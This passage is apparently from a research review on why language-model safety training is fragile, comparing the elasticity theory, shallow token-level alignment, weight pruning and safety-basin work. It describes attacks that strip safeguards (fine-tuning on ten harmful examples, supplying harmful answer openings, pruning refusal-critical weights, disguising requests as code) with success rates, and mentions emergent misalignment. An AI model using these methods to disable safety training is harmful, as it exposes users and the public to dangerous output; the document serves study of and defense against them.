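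According to the project page, "minimal" negative fine-tuning can undo "extensive" positive alignment. The extensive alignment in these experiments used at most 10,000 examples and a single kind of training, while the group's own PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. The experiments did not measure how many unsafe examples it would take to undo a commercial chatbot's safety training, which combines several methods and uses far more data.

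In models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 unsafe examples were enough to reverse SFT on as many as 10,000 safe ones, by the paper's KL measure. Adding more safe examples of the same kind didn't make the training harder to reverse. This finding is fairly secure within the range tested, so a developer who plans to release such a model's parameters can't rely on the number of safe examples alone to protect it.

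## Is safety training fragile because it changes only the first few words?

The group's rebound experiments left open how harmless data affects safety training, but other researchers had already tested this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two chatbots gave more harmful answers after being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Elasticity is one possible explanation. A better-known one is that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. This explains why attacks on the start of an answer work so well, but only part of the damage from fine-tuning.

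### The damage from harmless data

The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which had extensive safety training. Qi and colleagues gave them 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst rating. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

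| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Llama-2-7B-Chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | – | – | 0 | 18.8 |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |

Harmful data did far more damage with far fewer examples. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama 2 took only five updates to the model's parameters. Ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but trained the models to obey every instruction, raised the rate to as much as 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama 2.

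These results fit elasticity, which predicts some loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning. They also fit the two causes that Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023, catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, so the size and stability of the updates probably matter too.

### How a refusal begins

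In June 2024, the same month as the elasticity paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common cause for several of these weaknesses. The researchers call it shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. The published version (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

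Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests, and a Gemma chatbot began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

The researchers tested how much these openings matter by giving base models, which have had pretraining but no alignment training, the first words of a refusal and letting them write the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

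| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who start to refuse usually go on refusing, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Alignment training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to start its response with a short refusal phrase.

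However, every request in this experiment was harmful, and the researchers supplied the refusal each time. A chatbot that began every answer this way would be safe, but it would also refuse harmless requests. To be useful, it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes its first token. The experiment doesn't test that ability, which may take a lot of learning even if the resulting change shows up in only a few tokens.

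### Where the aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and base models token by token. They took harmful requests x and harmful answers y, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At each position t, they calculated

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The divergence measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ when both are given the request and the same first t − 1 tokens of the answer. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is a few tokens long, the aligned model's predictions are nearly the same as the base model's.

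Some of this fall probably has nothing to do with safety. Fewer next words are plausible in the middle of a sentence than at the beginning, so any two competent models should agree more in the middle. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same fall outside safety.

The models' behavior is stronger evidence. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, compared with almost none normally. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 percent of cases.

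Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to change more than its first few words. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model is scored on answers it writes itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalized. Suppose a harmful opening has probability 0.001 and the rest of the answer then follows with probability 0.9. The model will give the harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts, but nine times in ten if an attacker supplies the opening.

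### Why fine-tuning damages the opening first

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The training loss and the gradients, which determine how training changes the parameters, were largest for the first few tokens. The model's predictions also changed most for those tokens.

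Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in datasets of summaries or database queries start directly with the answer. This mismatch in style produces large updates to the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates disturb refusals too. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 22.1 percent. After more than 600 updates, the rate was only 25.5 percent.

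*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in newer models. The harmless examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most, and these were mainly tasks with short answers that clashed with the chatbot's wordy style.

In an appendix to their paper, Qi and colleagues report repeating ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. The warm-up reduced the final rate of harmful answers from 23.4 to 3.8 percent on the summaries and from 15.4 to 3.3 percent on database queries. The model learned both tasks as well as it had without the warm-up.

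This counts against elasticity as the main cause of the damage from harmless data in these cases. The warm-up did not change the pretraining, alignment or new data, so the dataset sizes in the elasticity theorem stayed the same. If a steady pull toward pretraining had caused the damage, it should still have acted over the hundreds of updates that followed. The warm-up made little difference when the new data were harmful. With 100 harmful examples, the final rate was 88.9 percent without a warm-up and 89.4 percent with one.

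### Training a model to recover

If safety training affects only the opening, one remedy is to train the model to stop after a bad start. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the refusal in the usual way. The other half, they put the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100. The training loss for such an example is

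−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

so the model learns to refuse even when its answer has already begun to comply. To preserve its general abilities, they mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers.

| Attack | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Text added to the prompt by automated search | 36.5 | 18.4 |
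| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Request disguised as code | 82.5 | 53.5 |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent, and its scores on other general tests barely changed. The safety improvement was largest for attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which most resemble the new training examples. It was much smaller for requests disguised as code, where poor handling of bad openings may not be the main problem.

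The protection also depended on the length of the harmful part of the training examples. When that part was at most five tokens long, the model gave harmful answers in 3.0 percent of cases after five supplied tokens but in 41.8 percent after 40. When the maximum was 100 tokens, the rate was only 6.7 percent even after 160 supplied tokens. The model had learned to recover at roughly the depths covered in training, and somewhat beyond them.

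### Protecting the first five tokens

The other remedy changes how later fine-tuning works. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss for each token with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log[π(yₜ)/π_aligned(yₜ)])

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is about 0.02 when βₜ is 2 and 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Training could then change the body of an answer much more freely than its opening.

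The table compares the two remedies on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each figure is the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | Ordinary SFT after recovery training | SFT with early tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
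| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Maths problems | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the damage from harmless data but left the model vulnerable to harmful data. Protecting the early tokens reduced the damage from both, but it lowered performance slightly on two of the tasks and more in maths, where accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7.

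The position of the limit mattered. A weak limit on every token left the rate at 86.2 percent after the 100 harmful examples. A strong limit on every token reduced it to 0.5 percent, but the model then learned almost nothing from the maths problems, scoring 2.1 percent. These comparisons are good evidence that the first few tokens have an unusually large effect on whether a model stays safe after fine-tuning.

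The protected runs also used the ten-update warm-up, which provided part of the protection. Without the warm-up, the rate was 29.1 percent instead of 4.6 percent after training on harmful examples, and 23.1 percent after training on dialogue summaries. The rate for dialogue summaries was about the same as with ordinary SFT, so the new loss alone gave no protection in that case.

This remedy works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose the new loss, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Recovery training stays in the released model, yet more than half of that model's answers were harmful after it was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper, considers deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient, according to Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak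 AI chatbots*.

### Later work on shallow alignment

Since then, researchers have questioned how shallow safety training is and why. A model may recognise harm well after the opening of an answer, even if it keeps writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examining the model's activations there. It reports that the further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The model's knowledge of harm therefore isn't limited to the first few words, although its tendency to act on that knowledge may be.

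The weakness extends beyond the first few words. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that inserting a few tokens at any point in an answer can change whether the rest is safe. On this view, shallow alignment is one case of a more general problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* traces the problem to next-token prediction, which favours continuing in the direction the text has already taken. This tendency can concentrate safety training on the early tokens, because they set the direction.

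Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how a small training update changes the chance of a safe answer. The formula multiplies each token's contribution by the probability that the model writes the text before it. They connect this to shallow alignment because a short opening is usually more probable than a longer one. That reason is weak, since the formula also adds up the contributions from all possible texts at each position, and the probabilities of those texts always sum to one.

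A better explanation is another factor in the formula, the chance that the finished answer will be safe multiplied by the chance that it won't. This factor is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time with no opening supplied and 2.1 percent of the time when the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". If every request had these average rates, the factor would fall from 0.22 to 0.02 once the model had written those words. Changes to later tokens would then have little effect on safety, so training would probably change those tokens little.

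Safety training can still affect more than the first few words without special recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in planned stages and measured how strongly it suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times as strong as with standard DPO, and the average between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer, so whether safety training affects only the first few words seems to depend partly on how developers train a model.

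### A few weights, a thin layer or a safe region

Other researchers have looked for the fragility in the model's parameters. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for parameters that matter for refusals but not for general tasks. They estimated each parameter's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero. After they removed fewer than 3 percent of the parameters, the 7B model failed to refuse over 90 percent of harmful requests, up from zero. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally.

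Freezing these parameters did not protect the model from the effects of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 50 ordinary Alpaca examples, the model failed to refuse 91 percent of harmful requests, whether the researchers had frozen none of its parameters or 48 percent of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. A small set of parameters can therefore be essential to refusals even if damage to those parameters is not why a fine-tuned model stops refusing.

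In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. They worked mainly with small models on artificial tasks, where they knew what each model could do. In one task, a model that counts one letter learns to count another. If the second letter always appears three more times than the first in the training data, the model can keep counting the first letter and add three. Removing a few neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, brings the old behavior back.

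This could explain, without appealing to dataset sizes, why safety training comes undone so quickly. A model that never lost the ability to answer harmful requests only has to lose the wrapper to start answering them again. But the evidence is clearest for counting tasks, and the test by Jain and colleagues that came closest to real language used models trained on simple children's stories.

Another approach treats safety as a region in the space of all possible parameter settings. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the parameters θ of four chatbots in random directions d and measured

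f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where α is the distance moved and S is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. S stayed about as low as in the original model for small values of α, then rose almost like a step. General ability declined gradually instead. Peng and colleagues call the flat area a safety basin and argue that harmful fine-tuning drags a model out of it.

Follow-up work tries to use the basin to protect models. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin and proposes a method meant to keep fine-tuning inside it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guarantee on how much safety a model can lose when fine-tuning moves its parameters a given distance. The guarantee strengthens in proportion to the size of the basin, but it applies only to the average safety of randomly perturbed copies of the fine-tuned model.

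The main difficulty is that this measure uses random directions, while fine-tuning moves a model in a particular one. With billions of parameters, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which harmful examples push the model. A model could have a wide basin by this measure and still be close to the basin's edge in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Shallow alignment and elasticity compared

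The main similarity between elasticity and shallow alignment is that both explain why a few harmful examples can undo a lot of safety training. They differ in most other ways.

| | Elasticity | Shallow alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Drift back toward pretraining | Attacks on the opening, and loss of safety in fine-tuning |
| Level of explanation | Relative sizes of the datasets | Position of tokens in an answer |
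| Larger models | Lose alignment faster | No prediction |
| More pretraining data | Alignment lost faster | No prediction |
| More safety examples of the same kind | Alignment lost faster | Little benefit beyond the opening |
| Remedies | Cleaner pretraining data and sturdier alignment methods | Recovery examples and protection for early tokens |

The remedies for shallow alignment have better evidence than the one proposed for elasticity, because Qi and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful material from the pretraining data, which they acknowledge is expensive, but they don't test whether this reduces elasticity.

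Elasticity conflicts more directly with the safety basin on model size, since Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in a larger model. Both results could still be right if a larger model tolerates random changes better but also learns faster from harmful examples.

Neither account gives developers much reason to collect more ordinary refusals, and neither does a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but with 1,000 examples the rate was still 22.1 percent.

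Measuring divergence over the whole answer or averaging it per token also affects what the measurement can detect. Suppose a pretrained model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 10 percent of the time, a safety-trained version does so 90 percent of the time, and both continue identically after the same opening. The KL divergence of the safety-trained version from the pretrained one is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, for the whole answer, but only 0.006 when averaged over 300 tokens. Ji and colleagues treated a model as having returned to its pretrained state once the divergence fell below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, a model could meet the threshold and still refuse most harmful requests.

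### Two meanings of "deep"

The two papers seem to give opposite advice. Qi and colleagues argue that deeper alignment is more robust, but Ji and colleagues define rebound as "the deeper alignment of models, the faster they return" to the pretrained distribution.

For Qi and colleagues, depth is how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches, whereas in Ji and colleagues' experiments it is how much alignment training the model has had. Training on 10,000 ordinary refusals is a lot of training but may affect only the first few tokens, while training on 256 recoveries adds little training but has an effect that extends much further into the answer.

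Ji and colleagues add to the confusion by using "deep" both ways. They cite Qi and colleagues as evidence that current alignment is superficial, and they call for "robust and deep alignment" in the list of contributions where they define rebound. Qi and colleagues are more careful, noting that safety may have several kinds of depth, including how well it survives later training.

Both claims can therefore be true, since more refusals of the same kind could make safety training easier to undo while training on recoveries makes it harder. If extra refusals mainly make a model overconfident in its opening words, the shallow account could explain the fast initial fall in rebound, but not why the more heavily trained model ends up less safe.

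### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would vary the two kinds of depth independently. Researchers could train four copies of one pretrained model, one for each combination of dataset size (1,000 or 10,000 safety examples) and example type (ordinary refusals or recoveries). They would then fine-tune each copy on harmful data and, separately, on neutral data, with the same learning rate and warm-up throughout. At regular intervals, they would count harmful answers and measure the divergence from the pretrained model at each token position.

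If the amount of training matters more to the loss of safety, the copies trained on 10,000 examples should become unsafe faster, regardless of the type of example. If token depth matters more, the copies trained on recoveries should stay safe longer at both amounts. The neutral data would show whether the models return toward their pretrained behavior throughout their answers or change mainly in the opening words.

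The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues' test of their recovery-trained model. After harmful fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for the original. It had received more safety training than the original, so if a simple version of rebound were true, it should have done worse. But the 256 added examples were few compared with Llama 2's earlier safety training, and the researchers measured the final result rather than how fast safety declined. They also didn't train another copy on the same examples without the harmful openings, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra refusals themselves.

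## Do aligned models really return to their pretraining behaviour?

Aligned models return only partly to their pretraining behaviour. Researchers outside the group have confirmed that a little fine-tuning in the opposite direction quickly reverses a model's safe behaviour, but they have also found that the reversed model keeps traces of its safety training. The evidence that pretraining itself causes the return is much weaker, and one team withdrew what looked like the clearest example.

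### From workshop poster to best paper

Ji and colleagues presented the elasticity work as a poster at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling. The 2025 version added a subtitle, *Evidence From Data Compression*, but the central claims in its abstract are the same, in nearly the same words.

Reviewers and area chairs nominated 117 papers for awards at ACL 2025, and a committee chose 39 of them across several categories, according to the conference proceedings (*The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2025). The elasticity paper was named a best paper, a category limited to 0.6 percent of accepted papers. The program chairs don't explain why the committee picked any particular paper, so the award shows that specialists thought highly of the work, but not whether the theorem, the experiments or the importance of the question persuaded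 them.

Later papers have mostly used or reinterpreted elasticity instead of disputing it. Bach and colleagues, for example, treat it as theoretical grounding for their method. They write that each dataset exerts an elastic force proportional to its size times the change in the model's divergence from that dataset, and conclude that the pretraining data pull on the model far more strongly than the alignment data.

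That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, under which the alignment data are easier to disturb but the pretraining data don't pull harder. The two forces are equal, as they are for the two joined springs.

### A rebound that doesn't depend on pretraining

Huang and colleagues offer the most developed alternative account. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state.

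The simplest case has answers that are one token long, and training on one token doesn't directly change the score of any other (an "identity kernel"). Let s be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Let aᵢ be the probability of answer i among the model's aligned answers, bᵢ its probability among the other answers, and tᵢ its frequency in the training data. A small step with learning rate η changes s by about

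Δs = η × s(1 − s) × [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)tᵢ − s Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) Σbᵢ²]

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the training data look more like the model's aligned answers than like its other answers. The remaining two terms are the rebound force.

The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. A model that always refuses in the same words has Σaᵢ² = 1. The sum is 0.5 for two equally likely refusals and 0.1 for ten.

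Suppose both sums are 0.5. If the model is 90 percent aligned, the rebound force is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.40, which pushes it toward less aligned answers. If it is 10 percent aligned, the force is +0.40, which pushes it toward more aligned answers. At 50 percent, the force is zero.

This symmetry weakens the case for a special pull toward pretraining. The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so a model that is 90 percent aligned gets the same push whether it learned that behaviour recently or in pretraining. A pretrained model that gave aligned answers only 10 percent of the time would get a push away from its pretrained behaviour.

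The rebound force falls to zero at a balance point that depends on how varied the refusals and harmful answers are. If refusals vary little (0.5) and harmful answers vary widely (0.1), the balance point is 17 percent aligned answers. Pretraining can influence this variety, but the balance point need not match the pretrained model's rate of aligned answers.

"Force" is also slightly misleading, because both terms come from the same training update. The formula puts the data in one term and the model's own probabilities in the other. If the training data match what the model already writes, the driving force in the 90 percent case is +0.40, which exactly cancels the rebound.

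A larger force doesn't always make alignment fall faster either, because the force is multiplied by s(1 − s). Suppose all the new data are harmful and match the model's own harmful answers, with both sums still at 0.5. The total force is then −0.9 for a model that is 90 percent aligned and −0.5 for one that is 50 percent aligned. Multiplying by s(1 − s) gives changes of −0.081η and −0.125η, so the more aligned model changes more slowly at first. For a model that is 99 percent aligned, the change is only −0.010η. Huang and colleagues describe strongly aligned states as more reversible, but in this simple case their formula supports that only until s reaches about two thirds, where alignment falls fastest.

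For full-length answers, the formula adds these effects over all token positions. It also needs a kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one piece of text changes predictions on another. Huang and colleagues assume the kernel's structure stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. They can't measure the forces directly in a large language model, so their experiments test only whether behaviour changes in the directions the theory predicts.

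### Reversal in newer models

The experiments used pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and, where its existing safety training didn't interfere, Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues first trained each model on Alpaca data to follow instructions. In the main experiment, they then trained the models on safe answers from BeaverTails, followed by unsafe ones, with 8,192 examples in each stage. They ran everything three times with different random seeds. No such repeats were reported for the original elasticity experiments.

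Huang and colleagues report that safety fell quickly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. This confirms the most practical part of rebound in newer models and with a different judge, Google's ShieldGemma. It offers less support for the claim that more alignment training makes the reversal faster, since the drop was rapid at every length of training.

They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, using emergent misalignment. This happens when training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained models on harmful or incorrect advice, then on good advice, and the misbehaviour dropped sharply within a few steps.

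This result doesn't separate the two theories, although it looks like the symmetry in the formula. The pretrained models were not broadly misaligned, so good advice also moved them back toward their pretrained behaviour. A sharper test would start with a pretrained model that already behaves well, make it behave even better, and then check whether it ends up behaving worse than it did at the start.

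Another experiment varied the narrowness of the safety training. All four datasets answered the same harmful requests, but with different degrees of variety:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences chosen at random
- ordinary safe answers written by Qwen3-8B
- the same safe answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on general Alpaca instructions. In both cases, models trained on narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when all the models started out equally safe.

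The Alpaca version is close to the neutral-data test missing from Ji and colleagues' work, since nothing in those instructions opposes safety. But the models had already trained on Alpaca during their warm-up, so the last stage may have restored behaviour from that earlier fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. Recipes or legal documents absent from the warm-up would have made a cleaner test.

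The datasets may also differ in response length, not only in variety. A single refusal sentence trains the model on only a few tokens, while a full safe answer trains it on many. The effect of the varied data may have lasted longer partly because training changed more than the opening words of the model's responses. Either way, using diverse safety data, as Huang and colleagues advise, is much easier than cleaning a pretraining corpus.

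### What a reversed model keeps

If a model had fully returned to its earlier state, it should relearn safety no faster than it did the first time. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a model on safe answers, reversed its behaviour with unsafe ones, and then added a third stage of training on safe answers. To make the comparison fair, they chose the second-stage checkpoint whose safety rate was closest to the original, usually within half a percentage point.

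Models with longer initial training relearned faster, and this held for positive film reviews, negative film reviews and harmful advice. Huang and colleagues call this effect rehearsal priming.

They also measured how well each reversed Gemma model still predicted the data from its first stage. The table gives the average loss per token over three runs, so lower numbers mean better prediction. The zero-step column shows the base model.

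| First-stage data | 0 steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 2.99 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| Negative reviews | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| Safe answers | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Harmful advice | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.14 |

For safe answers, a loss of 1.38 corresponds to a typical token probability of 25 percent, and a loss of 1.04 corresponds to 35 percent. The reversed model was no safer than the original by the judge's count, but it still assigned much higher probability to safe answers.

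Some of the difference from the base model probably comes from skills that the second stage also teaches, such as writing reviews or answering questions. A model trained only on the second stage would have shown how much. The comparison between 128 and 1,024 steps is more reliable evidence, because all those models went through both stages. In that comparison, the loss fell by 0.10 for safe answers but only by about 0.02 for reviews, and harmful advice showed no steady trend.

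These results can be true even though Ji and colleagues found that reversed models came within a KL divergence of 0.01 of their pretrained versions. KL divergence gives little weight to rare answers, so two models could write almost the same things and still assign quite different probabilities to a careful refusal that neither would normally give.

Because of faster relearning, repairing a model after customers have fine-tuned it may take less training than the original alignment did. Faster relearning also makes it harder to certify a model that once misbehaved. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a few steps of harmful training brought the misbehaviour back after training on good advice had apparently removed it. Two models can pass the same safety test and still differ greatly in how easily further training will make them fail it.

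### Which examples move a model toward pretraining

Bach and colleagues measured each training example's gradient norm, which indicates how strongly the example would change the model's parameters. They hypothesised that examples with large gradients correspond to behaviour that alignment training had changed, so training on them would undo the change.

To test this, they fine-tuned two chatbots on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random selection. They then measured how far each model had diverged from its pretrained and aligned versions, and the share of harmful requests it answered.

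| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

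Fine-tuning on examples with larger gradients left both models further from their aligned versions and closer to their pretrained ones. This is some of the better evidence for elasticity, because the fine-tuning data were harmless and the models moved in the predicted direction.

The Llama results also show that a model can become much less safe without returning most of the way to its pretrained behaviour. After training on the largest gradients, the model was still much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51), but it answered 15.1 percent of harmful requests, up from 3.2 percent before fine-tuning.

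Style may explain part of the movement. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Learning to give short answers removes some of the wordiness that chatbots acquire in alignment training. That could bring a model closer to its pretrained version whether or not it becomes less safe.

Bach and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the models' parameters. They subtracted the aligned model's parameters from the pretrained model's to get a "reversion direction" and compared it with the gradients of individual examples. Because almost any two directions look perpendicular among billions of parameters, they used only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the model.

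In selected parts of the final layer, larger gradients lined up somewhat better with this direction. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, so gradient size accounted for 3 to 17 percent of the variation. In Llama's final-layer MLP, one of the two main kinds of component in a layer, the average alignment was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for moderate ones. There was no relationship in the middle layers or in Llama's final layer as a whole. The paper labels the Qwen model as 7B in the main text but 1.5B in the appendix.

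A more basic problem is that the positive figures count against Bach and colleagues' hypothesis, unless the calculation has a reversed sign. Training reduces the loss by moving parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. By the paper's definitions, a positive match between an example's gradient and the reversion direction therefore means that training on the example moves those parameters away from the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues call the gradient analysis preliminary and point out that their method doesn't depend on it.

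The method leaves out examples with unusually large gradients. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chatbots on four tasks in a row. After each task they measured the share of harmful requests the chatbot answered, and they averaged the results. Filtering lowered this average from 36.7 to 10.2 percent for Qwen2.5, from 44.2 to 18.3 percent for Llama-3.1 and from 16.6 to 6.0 percent for Qwen3. Training on a random subset instead gave 31.1, 31.9 and 11.8 percent, so using less data explains only part of the improvement.

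A penalty for diverging from the aligned model barely helped two of the chatbots and left the third slightly worse, with rates of 33.5, 43.6 and 17.8 percent. If a general drift toward pretraining caused the loss of safety, the penalty should have helped more. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but the result suggests that the particular examples matter more than how far a model moves overall. Filtering increases computation by about 51 percent.

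### Changing what a model would return to

If aligned models drift back toward their pretraining behaviour, better pretraining should make that behaviour safer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about aligned AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later alignment training reduced the differences between models but didn't eliminate them.

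The scores came from questions that describe a situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. They measure which action a model picks when asked, and it may act differently as an agent with real tools.

In an early draft, the extra documents amounted to 500 million tokens, about 0.1 percent of all the text the model had been trained on by the end of pretraining. They were added in a late phase of training and dealt directly with how an AI should act. The total size of the pretraining data does not easily explain such a large effect. The text's relevance and when it appears in training seem to matter much more.

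Ji and colleagues had suggested removing harmful material from pretraining data. The draft partly tested this, because one of its models was trained on data with most of the text about AI filtered out. Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding examples of good behaviour reduced them more.

In the same project, the researchers also ran a close to ideal test of elasticity. They gave models with different pretraining the same alignment training, on more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, then fine-tuned them on multiple-choice and programming questions unrelated to alignment. If pretraining has a lasting influence, the models should diverge again, each moving back toward its own earlier behaviour.

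At first, some aligned models appeared to do so. Models trained on ordinary or negative text about AI returned to the misalignment rates they had shown before alignment training, while those trained on filtered or positive text stayed aligned, and some improved. The researchers described this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data.

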